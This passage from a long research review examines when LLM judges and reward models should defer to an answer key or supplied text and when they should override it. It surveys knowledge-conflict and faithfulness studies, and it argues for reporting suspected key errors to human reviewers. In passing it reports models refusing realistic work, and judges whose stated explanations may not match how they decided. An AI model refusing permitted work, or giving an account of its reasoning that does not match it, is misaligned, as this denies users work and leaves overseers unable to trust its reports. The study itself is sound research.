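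The judge reaches the true verdict if the evidence is right and it gives way, or if the evidence is wrong and it doesn't. So

accuracy = d(1 − q) + (1 − d)p

A confined judge always defers, so p and q are zero and its accuracy is d. Overriding is more accurate only if the judge corrects more errors than it introduces, which means (1 − d)p must be greater than dq.

If the evidence is right in 90 percent of the disagreements (d = 0.9), a confined judge scores 0.90. A judge that keeps its own belief 80 percent of the time when the evidence is wrong (p = 0.8) and 5 percent of the time when it is right (q = 0.05) scores slightly better, at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935. A judge that keeps its belief 30 percent of the time in either case scores only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. At this value of d, overriding the evidence helps only if p is more than nine times q, so the judge has to know when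 to trust itself as well as know a lot. Researchers can measure p and q by giving a judge evidence that they know to be right or wrong, as some have done with fact-checkers.

The value of d depends on how often the judge is right, as well as on the share of keys that are right. Suppose 9 percent of keys are wrong, as in RuleArena Tax, and the judge's own answers are right 60 percent of the time, whether or not the key is. Then the key is right and the judge wrong on 36.4 percent of questions, and the judge is right and the key wrong on 5.4 percent, so d is about 0.87. If the judge is right 95 percent of the time, those figures become 4.55 and 8.55 percent, and d drops to about 0.35.

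In general, d falls below one half exactly when the judge's own answers are right more often than the key. Even a judge that ignored the key completely would then be more accurate than one confined to it. The case for overriding the key therefore gets stronger as models improve, unless the keys improve too.

The physics audit may be an example. Excluding the four grader errors, GPT-5.6-Sol disagreed with the key on 94 questions, and reviewers blamed the model for eight. Ansari and colleagues don't count how many of the other 86 it got right, and a badly posed question may have no right answer. But they do say that the model often reached a correct solution despite a wrong key, and if it did so on more than eight of those questions, d was below one half. However, these were questions the model had failed every time, so they probably include an unusually large share of the bad keys. Among all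 the questions on which a single attempt disagrees with the key, d would be higher.

### Marking by the key and reporting the error

Defenders of confinement can accept all of this and still tell the judge to follow the key, as long as it reports suspected errors separately. Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to write down any error they found in the reference answer, but to "always enter the grade as if the reference is correct."

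The same formula shows why this is attractive. Suppose the judge reports an error whenever it would otherwise have overridden the key, and a person checks every report and settles it correctly. Accuracy is then d + (1 − d)p, which is never lower than d. When d is 0.9, reporting instead of overriding raises the better judge's accuracy from 0.935 to 0.98 and the worse judge's from 0.66 to 0.93. False alarms take up the reviewer's time but don't lower accuracy. For every 100 disagreements, the better judge would send the reviewer about 12 reports, eight of them justified, and the worse judge would send 30, three of them justified.

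People who audit benchmarks already work roughly this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that no more than one of its models had answered correctly, and compared those questions with the original exam materials. Two questions from a high-school exam had wrong answer keys. The others were hard, relied on images or referred to other questions. Zhai, Ansari and their colleagues also used disagreement with models to find suspect questions, and left the decision to experts.

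This is harder in training, where a judge may give millions of verdicts and nobody will read all its reports. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed benchmarks can reinforce wrong behavior and penalise correct reasoning. Developers could leave flagged questions out of the reward until somebody has checked them. The judge would still influence which questions count, but it couldn't reward an answer that the key rejects.

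Reward models usually have no answer key, and a judge without a key can't report errors in it. Kranti and Vajjala recommend first testing such a judge on a sample of questions that do have reference answers. If its verdicts change a lot when it sees those answers, its own knowledge probably isn't good enough to judge without them.

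## When models override a text that contradicts them

Most studies of how often models keep their own answers despite contrary evidence use a simpler task than judging, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. A judge is also given someone else's answer, so these results are only a rough guide to how judges behave. But they show which texts models tend to follow and which they tend to override.

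### Swapped names and invented passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used entity substitution, a method in which a program finds the name, place, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with a different one. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked who the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany."

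The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then calculated a memorization ratio, o / (o + s), where o is how often the model gives the original answer after the swap and s is how often it gives the substitute. If it gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29 percent.

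The main models were versions of T5. One trained on news questions kept the original answer in up to 75 percent of cases, and one trained on more general questions did so in up to 20 percent. The ratio rose with model size. On questions whose answers had come up in training, it went from under 15 percent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion. Training probably caused some of this reliance on memory. Models relied on memory more if the passages in their training had often lacked the answer, presumably because reading those passages hadn't helped much.

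Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models readily changed their answers. They asked a model a question, recorded its answer, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different one. One of these passages described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of its royal palace. When models saw two such passages and no passage supporting their original answer, the memorization ratio, which measures how often a model kept its original answer rather than switching to the passages' answer, was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4.

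The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they used different passages. Xie and colleagues also tried entity substitution, and the models they tested (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2) mostly kept their original answers, as T5 had. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the old answer. For example, if a sentence about the US capital mentions the Washington Monument, it still does after "London" replaces "Washington D.C."

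Coherence may not be the whole explanation. The Néma passage cites a French government website and makes its claim three times, so the invented passages were probably also more emphatic than the altered ones.

Models kept their own answers much more often when some of the text supported those answers. With one passage supporting GPT-4's answer and one contradicting it, the ratio was about 65 percent, and it reached 80 percent for questions about the most popular subjects. Even with two passages contradicting the answer and only one supporting it, the ratio was about 50 percent. A verifier that reads several search results will often encounter this kind of mixed evidence.

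### Real documents

People usually give a model a document because they think the document is right. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* therefore used real documents instead of invented passages. It took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory and gave the models a document containing the right answer. One question was about which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873. The answer from memory was malaria, and the answer in the document was cholera.

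The three open models in the main experiment kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In about a fifth of cases, they replaced it with another wrong answer, so poor reading was a bigger problem than keeping the original answer.

Models kept a wrong answer from memory more often if it also appeared in the document. For example, one document names Coldplay as the main act of a Super Bowl halftime show and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model's answer from memory was Beyoncé. To test this effect, the researchers added each model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text." On one dataset, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept from 1.4 to 12.5 percent. The researchers think larger models may have less of this bias, but the largest open models they tested still had it. Graders could be especially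 vulnerable, because the response they are marking may contain the same wrong answer they would give from memory.

The low rates in this study depend partly on the choice of questions, because many of a model's wrong answers are only guesses.

### Familiar subjects

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested the idea that models are harder to sway about things they know well. They compare the probability a model gives to each answer a before and after it reads a context c along with the question q. The persuasion score of the context is

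ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a model gives Ljubljana a 90 percent chance of being the capital of Slovenia, and Oz 10 percent. After reading that the capital is Oz, it gives them 20 and 80 percent. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. A context that changes nothing scores 0. The susceptibility score of a question about some person or place is the average of ψ over many contexts.

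Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six Pythia models, using 122 kinds of question about real and invented people, places and things. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the real ones had significantly lower susceptibility scores in 73 kinds when the questions were open-ended, and in 61 when they were yes-or-no. The gap generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference.

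These scores count any change in the probabilities, including a change towards the model's original answer, so they don't measure overrides directly. But they fit Xie and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 stuck to its original answer most often on popular subjects. If the pattern holds for judges, they will be most likely to override the evidence on well-known facts, where their memory is also most likely to be right.

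### The same conflict in five tasks

In nearly all of this research, models had to answer from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task. They later added GPT-5.2 to their five open models.

Sun and colleagues started with questions that have two documented answers, each with its own passage. One asks about the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai. According to one passage, many residents fish for a living, and according to the other, many work in fields like IT, medicine and engineering. To find out what a model believed, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They used a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This reduces the risk that the model is agreeing with whatever the user suggests, although they acknowledge that some risk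 remains. The number of questions that passed ranged from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

Each question came with an agreeing passage, which supported the model's belief, and a plausible contrary passage, which was the real passage for the other answer. GPT-4o then wrote an implausible contrary passage. In one of these, the US Navy starts using the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, more than twenty years before the country declared independence.

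The models had five tasks:

- **Extraction:** copy the sentence in the passage that answers the question.
- **Passage only:** answer from the passage and ignore outside knowledge.
- **Memory only:** ignore the passage and answer from belief.
- **Passage and memory:** combine the two, and give both answers if they conflict.
- **Two passages:** read an agreeing passage and a contrary one, and report both answers.

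All the tasks except extraction were multiple-choice, with four options. The passage-only task is the closest to what a confined judge has to do.

Contrary passages did little harm in the extraction task, and several models did slightly better with implausible ones. But in the passage-only task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one. In the memory-only task, it scored 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 33.7 percent with a plausible contrary passage and 71.8 percent with an implausible one. The table compares these memory-only scores with those of two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

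| Model and instruction | Agreeing passage | Plausible contrary passage | Implausible contrary passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage only | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, memory only | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2, memory only | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

Sun and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's 31-point loss as the largest of any model, but by their own figures Qwen2.5-14B lost almost 46.

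These models couldn't fully ignore either source when told to. GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on its memory when told to use only the passage, and on the passage when told to use only its memory. The instruction affects the models' answers, but so does how believable the passage is, even when the instruction makes that irrelevant. That's a problem for confinement, because a confined judge should follow an odd answer key as readily as a sensible one. A small test of GPT-4o as a judge suggested that judges have the same difficulty.

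A lower score in the passage-only task doesn't prove that the model went back to its own belief, because it could also have picked one of the other two options. Badly written passages are a less likely explanation, since two other models had checked that each one led to its intended answer.

### Firmer instructions and repeated text

Sun and colleagues tested whether a more forceful instruction would help, trying three versions on two of the smaller models, from "try to" up to "you MUST strictly and exclusively." In the memory-only task, Mistral-7B scored 48 percent with an agreeing passage and 19 percent with a plausible contrary one under the weakest wording. The strongest wording raised those scores to 55 and 23 percent but didn't close the gap between them. OLMo2-7B did much worse under the strongest wording, with its average over all tasks falling from 45 to 31.

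In the passage-only task, Mistral-7B did better with contrary passages than with agreeing ones under all three wordings. This is hard to explain, since its score in the main experiment had dropped from 65 percent with agreeing passages to 29 percent with plausible contrary ones. The figures for the smaller models may therefore depend heavily on details of the prompt.

The researchers also tried adding an explanation of why the contrary answer was right. With a plausible passage, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's passage-only score from 70.2 to 85.5 percent but lowered its memory-only score from 25.7 to 4.1 percent. The explanations made the passages longer, so as a control the researchers repeated the original passage to about the same length.

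In the passage-only task, repeating the passage worked about as well as the explanation, and sometimes better. It also did less harm in the memory-only task. In the tasks that called for both answers, it reduced errors, but those that remained tended to favor the answer that appeared more often.

Models apparently give a passage more weight when it is repeated, even though the second copy contains no new evidence. This may be part of why the repetitive Néma passage was so effective. Someone running a judge could use repetition to make it pay more attention to a document, but the writer of a dishonest document could use the same trick.

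A model may have no simple internal switch that controls whether it uses its memory or the text it is given. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, the attention heads that promote memory and those that promote context can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

### Reasoning from a premise that isn't true

A confined judge sometimes has to accept a statement it believes is false and still use the rest of what it knows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied this combination in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

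Their main test used yes-or-no questions about causes, so random guessing would score 50 percent. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one thing causes another, and then asked whether something else follows. They tested GPT-4o both with a direct question and with an instruction to think step by step, and they tested GPT-5 in Thinking mode.

The models scored between 90 and 100 percent when the premise agreed with their prior knowledge, for example that heavy rain causes flooding. They scored 60 to 75 percent when the premise was new to them. One such premise was that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted their prior knowledge, the models did little better than chance. For example, one premise was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether heavy rain promotes the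 growth of cacti.

The questions may explain some of the failure. "Yes" may not be the only sensible answer to the one about cacti, because a larger desert could have more cacti even if the rain didn't help any of them. The direct prompt also told the model to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context," which is the opposite of what people usually tell a judge.

Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples. This raised its score on new premises to about 90 percent but made little difference on contradictory ones.

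To see what such training does, the researchers trained small models from scratch on a made-up network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with altered premises. The models soon learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, as in asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if New York were in Canada. When the researchers instead included questions with altered premises from the start of training, accuracy approached 100 percent on every type of question. So models of this kind can learn when to set a fact aside, though a short round of fine-tuning didn't teach them to.

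The small models relied too much on the premise, while the commercial ones relied too much on memory. Yamin and colleagues suspect the commercial models did so because companies train them to be factual. If so, training a chatbot to repeat fewer falsehoods may also make it worse at using evidence that contradicts its memory.

### Newer models

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They chose questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time with no passage. Another model then wrote a convincing case for a wrong answer, without being told that the answer was wrong. One question was about a patient with a stab wound who needs fluid drained from around the heart. The false passage recommends draining the space around the lungs instead.

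In the multiple-choice test, the models usually accepted the passage's answer, and only about a third of their responses mentioned a conflict. They mostly kept their own answers only on an older benchmark with openly absurd passages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept theirs most often. But nobody had told the models to follow the passage, so keeping the right answer didn't violate an instruction.

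Luo and colleagues also asked the models to use the false passages in realistic work, such as updating an emergency department's trauma protocol. Plausibility mattered here too, as the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible passages but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse.

These results suggest that current models are unlikely to override contradicting evidence across the board. They will usually accept convincing errors in the evidence, which is what confinement is meant to achieve. They are more likely to override evidence that looks wrong to them, such as a deliberately altered answer key or an unusual policy.

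### Size and step-by-step reasoning

It's less clear whether larger models override the evidence more. They did with entity substitution, both in the T5 experiments and when Xie and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 2 and of Vicuna. But with coherent passages, size made almost no difference to Llama 2, whose memorization ratio with two contrary passages was 2.6 percent at 7 billion parameters and 3.0 percent at 70 billion.

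In the passage-only task, a plausible contrary passage lowered the larger Qwen2.5 model's score by 17 points and the smaller one's by 32. An implausible passage lowered the larger model's score by 46 points and the smaller one's by 36. Perhaps larger models are better at telling believable text from unbelievable text, and respond more strongly to the difference. But this is only one pair of models, and they answered different sets of questions because their beliefs differed.

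There is less evidence about the effect of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-4o performed near chance on contradictory premises with or without step-by-step prompting, but they tested GPT-5 only in Thinking mode. Sun and colleagues don't report a reasoning setting for GPT-5.2. Luo and colleagues gave their five models equivalent reasoning budgets but didn't test them with reasoning turned off.

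Reasoning gives a model more chance to apply an instruction to use only the passage, but also more chance to detect that the passage is wrong, so it could make the model either less or more likely to override the text. In the multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues, all five models were much more likely to keep their own answer when their written justification flagged the conflict. In their reasoning, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often identified a conflict that they didn't mention in their answer.

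To settle the matter, researchers could test several sizes of one model family, each with reasoning off and with several reasoning budgets. They should give every version the same questions, limited to those that all versions reliably answer correctly without a passage. They would also need to include passages that support the correct answers, because otherwise they might mistake a general improvement in reading for a drop in overrides.

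The models should answer each question twice, once with an instruction to use only the passage and once with an instruction to use only memory. For each run, the researchers would count how many answers follow the passage, the model's belief or neither. If reasoning makes models better at ignoring the source they are told to ignore, they will follow the passage more often under the first instruction and less often under the second. An increase under both instructions would mean that reasoning only makes them rely more on the passage.

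## How reward models score on benchmarks of faithfulness to a text

Faithfulness benchmarks measure how closely a model keeps to a supplied text. Most test models that write answers, but a few test reward models and other judges, which have to detect when an answer goes beyond the text.

### Tests for models that write answers

FaithEval pairs questions with defective passages. It has 4,992 pairs, according to *FaithEval*, a guide to the test from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Some passages leave out the answer, and the model passes if it answers "unknown." Others contradict each other, and the model has to report the conflict. The rest contradict common knowledge, and the model has to give the passage's answer anyway. In the benchmark's original results, the best models from different developers scored from about 30 to about 77 percent across the three tasks.

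FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark, calls for longer answers. The model gets a document and a request, and must respond using only the document. The response passes if it addresses the request and the document supports its claims. Language models grade the responses (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Does Context Matter?*).

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asks each question twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical text that lacks the key information. A faithful model should answer from the first text and say "I don't know" when given the second. If it still gives the correct answer with the second text, it probably remembered it, although it could have guessed. Using both texts catches models that abstain a lot as well as models that always answer, either of which would do well on one kind of text.

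The researchers started with existing question sets. Where a question depended on several facts, they replaced one with an irrelevant fact. For the other questions, a language model removed or blurred the key information, and two postgraduate students checked the result. The researchers told all 39 models to answer only from the text. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Answered without enough text | Abstained despite enough text | Right both times |
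|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32.1 | 5.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |

Qwen3.5-9B scored highest, at 64.4 percent. For 35 of the 39 models, answering without enough text was clearly the more common error. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the text didn't contain it, and within most model families the larger models did so more often. All 39 are open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may behave differently.

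Twelve of the Qwen models were tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually made them worse at abstaining. Ten answered much more often when the text was insufficient, one hardly changed, and Qwen3.5-9B improved a lot. This doesn't mean that reasoning made them more likely to override a text that contradicts them.

One part of the benchmark does create knowledge conflicts. It has 791 questions, each with a true passage and a passage altered to support a false answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B gave the passage's answer 90 percent of the time when the passage was true and 54 percent when it was false. It rarely abstained in either case, so about 42 percent of its answers to the false passages differed from the passage's answer. Many of these probably gave the true answer from memory, but Zhang and colleagues don't count them separately.

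Some of that gap could also come from the grader, a language model that the researchers used to sort the responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For the altered passages, the grader had to mark a false answer as right if it matched the passage. Whenever it relied on its own knowledge instead, it would have counted a faithful answer as wrong.

The risk in a benchmark like FACTS Grounding is that the grader will be too lenient. If a response adds a true fact that the document doesn't contain, a grader that learned the fact in training may accept it. The reliability of faithfulness scores therefore depends on the judges.

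### ContextualJudgeBench

Xu and colleagues created ContextualJudgeBench to test those judges. For each item, the judge gets a request, a text and two responses, and has to pick the better response. It must apply four criteria in a fixed order:

- **Refusal:** if the text doesn't contain the answer, a response that declines to answer is better than one that gives an answer. If the text does contain it, the response that answers is better.
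- **Faithfulness:** if both responses answer, the better one is the one that sticks to facts from the text.
- **Completeness:** if both are equally faithful, the better one covers more of what the user asked for.
- **Conciseness:** if both are equally complete, the better one has less unnecessary material.

In one pair, the question is which team has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, and the text is about the 2015 draft. Both responses correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves. One adds that the Los Angeles Lakers have the first pick in 2018, which the text doesn't support. That response should lose, even if it does better on the later criteria.

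The benchmark has 2,000 pairs of responses in eight splits of about 250. Two splits test refusals, one with answerable questions and one with unanswerable ones. The other six cover three more criteria, each with one split for answers to questions and one for summaries. Some pairs come from datasets in which people had already rated the responses. For the rest, a language model followed instructions to write one of the responses, for example by inventing claims or leaving out part of a good answer.

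Judges often favor a response because of its position in the prompt. The researchers therefore showed each pair once in each order and gave credit only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent on average, and a judge that always picked the first response would score zero.

The researchers tested 11 models trained as judges and nine general-purpose models. OpenAI's o1 did best, at 55.3 percent. The table shows scores for o1 and four other models.

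| Judge | Refusal, answerable | Refusal, unanswerable | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries | Conciseness, questions | All eight splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 15.3 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 20.4 | 51.9 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 60.8 | 54.8 | 44.7 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 43.4 |
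| Skywork-Critic-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 21.6 | 39.6 |

Today's best models would very likely score higher than these older ones. The pattern of errors is more informative than the total scores, because a judge can fail this test without using any outside knowledge.

### Length, order and the habit of answering

On conciseness, o1 did worse than random guessing. In the split that includes questions, the better responses averaged 116 tokens (words or parts of words) and the worse ones 281, so o1 apparently chose the longer response.

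Xu and colleagues also ran the test with a prompt that gave only the criterion for the split being tested. This raised o1's score for concise answers from 15.3 to 64.3 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 15.7 to 90.6 percent. The judges could evidently identify the shorter, better response but had given other qualities more weight. Since changing the criterion corrected many of these errors, stored facts about the subject are unlikely to have caused them.

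The order of the responses caused other errors. In the order where it scored higher, o1 picked the right response in about 66 percent of pairs, but it was right in both orders for only 55 percent. So in at least 11 percent of pairs, its choice depended on which response came first.

Imported knowledge isn't a good explanation for the low scores on unanswerable questions, although these scores look more like evidence of it because the judges preferred an answer that wasn't in the text. A language model had made up the wrong answers, so a judge that knew the subject would often have had a reason to reject them. Length can't explain the scores either, because the two responses in these pairs averaged 64 and 63 tokens.

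Xu and colleagues suspect that training causes judges to undervalue correct refusals. The training examples probably include few of them, so judges learn to prefer responses that answer the question. The results for models built on Llama 3.1 70B fit this explanation. The original model chose the correct refusal in 48 percent of pairs, but two judges trained from it, SFRJudge-70B and Skywork-Critic-70B, did so in only 32 and 11 percent. Both were much better than the original at rejecting a refusal when the text did contain the answer.

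A high score on refusals can be just as misleading. When the prompt told the small Llama 3.1 8B to give priority to valid refusals, its score on unanswerable questions rose from 43 to 94 percent, but its score on answerable questions fell from 28 percent to zero. The model seems to have chosen the refusal almost every time, whatever the text contained, so its score on unanswerable questions alone would have made it look like an excellent confined judge.

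Judges also reached some correct verdicts using the wrong criterion. For six judges, the researchers had GPT-4o check whether the explanations of correct verdicts used the intended criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when they counted only the verdicts whose explanations did. The explanations for refusals and faithfulness mostly used the intended criterion, but many of those for completeness and conciseness didn't. This check is limited because a judge's explanation may not describe how it reached the verdict.

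Judges can also become less accurate as texts get longer. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on texts of different lengths. Most did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50 percent, the chance rate for choosing between two responses. Sometimes a judge's explanation favored one response but its verdict chose the other, and sometimes the judge didn't use the required format. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored zero on one task. A judge that was guessing or relying on memory would normally get some pairs right, so a score of zero suggests that the judge failed to read the text properly or to format its answer correctly.

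### Reward models and the length of a response

The judges in the main ContextualJudgeBench results write out a verdict. The order of the responses doesn't affect reward models that score each response separately, so their chance accuracy is 50 percent instead of 25.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) scored a range of open models this way on 373 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench. Before further training, the general-purpose models scored only 54 to 62 percent. Three specialist reward models did no better, scoring 46 to 61 percent.

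Most of these models preferred an answer to a refusal whether or not the text contained the answer. The general-purpose models picked the right response in 74 to 93 percent of pairs when the question was answerable, but in only 20 to 36 percent when it was not. Skywork-Reward-8B, a specialist model, chose the correct refusal 2 percent of the time.

To get a number from an ordinary language model, the researchers used the probability it gives to the response. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

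s = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

where T is the number of tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the score or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Suppose a refusal has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and an answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. With natural logarithms, the refusal scores about −12 and the answer about −22. The refusal wins, even though the model finds each token of the answer much more likely.

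Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −1.2 for the refusal and −0.22 for the answer, so the answer now scores higher. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a model appears to prefer abstaining or answering. Franzone and colleagues used the sum on ContextualJudgeBench and the average on their own legal benchmark.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the effect of the sum. When the model judged pairs by writing out its verdicts, it chose the more concise answer in only 11 percent of them, where chance is 25 percent. When the researchers scored responses by summed log-probability, it chose the concise answer in 88 percent of pairs, where chance is 50 percent. The model favored long responses under one method and short ones under the other, so we can learn little from either result about how it uses the text.

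### A legal benchmark

Franzone and colleagues built their legal benchmark from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they prepared six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the passage with the answer, and three left out that passage and others on the same topic. Four language models answered each question using each of its six sets, which produced 2,400 responses.

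These models correctly abstained 95 percent of the time when the passages were random, but only 74 percent of the time when a search tool had picked incomplete passages that resembled the question. A judge probably has the same difficulty, because an unsupported answer looks more convincing next to a text on a similar subject.

Another language model labelled the responses, and the researchers used the labels to build 1,220 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. One question asks whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The passage says the court may excuse a juror who can't be impartial, so the preferred response answers "no." The rejected response claims the passage doesn't contain enough information.

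No lawyers checked the labels. When three more models labelled the responses, 92 percent of the preferences stayed the same, but the four models agreed much less about faithfulness than about whether a response was a refusal.

In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, the choice is between answering and abstaining. Only 169 depend on which of two answers is more faithful. In the 957 pairs, refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens and answers about 100. The answer was the preferred response in 610 of those pairs, so a grader could be right in about 64 percent of them by ignoring the legal text and always choosing the longer response.

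### What training on pairs achieved

To remove the shortcut, Franzone and colleagues had refusals and other rejected responses rewritten to about the same length as the good answers. They then trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often two small models chose the right response on the legal benchmark after training on different pairs.

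| Training pairs | Ministral-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Legal, original lengths | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| Both, original lengths | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Legal, balanced lengths | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| Both, legal pairs with balanced lengths | 84.9 | 81.4 |

Ministral-8B's best result was a gain of 25.6 points. The original legal pairs helped less than pairs unrelated to law, presumably because the differences in length hid what the models were supposed to learn. However, the test pairs seem to have been rewritten in the same way as the balanced training pairs, so some of the gain may come from recognising the style of the rewritten refusals.

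The gains on ContextualJudgeBench were smaller. Ministral-8B rose from 56.8 to 72.7 percent, and it improved most on unanswerable questions, from 30 to 78 percent. On faithfulness, it rose from 74 to 80 percent for answers to questions and stayed at 57 percent for summaries. Each of these figures comes from only about 50 pairs, so the small differences mean little, but the model clearly learned more about refusals than about spotting unsupported claims.

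Ministral-8B also improved on questions about American housing law, which wasn't in its training. It was given the relevant statute and had to choose between "yes" and "no." Before training, it nearly always chose "yes," so it was right on every question where the answer was "yes" and on 0.3 percent of those where the answer was "no." This failure had little to do with housing law or the statute. After training, it was right on 61 percent of the "yes" questions and 74 percent of the "no" questions. It gained only about four points on questions from the American bar exam, which need more legal reasoning.

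*RAGferee*, by Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), reports similar success with only 4,000 training pairs. The researchers had a range of models answer search questions using retrieved documents, and DeepSeek-V3, another language model, labelled the answers. The preferred response answered the question correctly from the documents in nine-tenths of the pairs and rightly declined to answer in the rest. The researchers then trained four reward models of 7 to 24 billion parameters.

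These reward models scored 70.0 to 75.2 percent on ContextualJudgeBench. Existing reward models tested in the same way scored 50 to 60 percent, although their developers had trained them on up to 2.4 million pairs. The new models' scores are not directly comparable with o1's 55.3 percent, because chance is 50 percent for the reward models and 25 percent for o1. Coman and colleagues also trained versions that name the better of two responses and must be right with the responses in both orders. Those versions scored 47 to 54 percent, slightly below o1.

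When the researchers left the documents out of training, the reward models scored only 52 to 57 percent. Training only on which answers people or models prefer isn't enough, because the same answer can be faithful to one document and unsupported by another.

A model can also learn the wrong pattern from documents when the training data is unbalanced. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer or abstain, using one source for texts with answers and another for texts without. The model learned to recognise the source, so it answered 63 percent of the unanswerable questions from the first source and abstained on 62 percent of the answerable questions from the second. When the researchers swapped the sources, the errors reversed. Training on both versions of each question mostly fixed this and roughly doubled the share of questions the model got right in both versions.

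### Scores that hardly need the documents

Coman and colleagues also tried RAG-RewardBench, another benchmark for reward models that judge answers based on documents. Their own models did worse on it than the ordinary reward models, which scored 67 to 74 percent. To find out why, they reran the test without the documents, and the ordinary models lost only three to five points.

An ordinary reward model could therefore score up to 70 percent on this benchmark without seeing the documents. Its memory may have helped, and so may its preference for a certain style, just as the wording of the claims in FEVER gave away many of the labels. The researchers' own models scored higher without the documents, and the researchers concluded that the benchmark depends more on general preferences than on the documents. Training may also have made the models react badly to documents unlike the ones they had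 learned from.

A developer who wants a reward model that keeps to the text could choose one with a high score on RAG-RewardBench and still get one that mostly ignores the text. Running the benchmark again without the documents would reveal this.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model starts as a language model with stored facts and habits, and it may keep some of them after training on preferences.

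When the score is a log-probability, as in the legal study, this follows from the arithmetic. For responses A and B, the gap after training is

[log p(A) − log p(B)] after = [log p(A) − log p(B)] before + change from training

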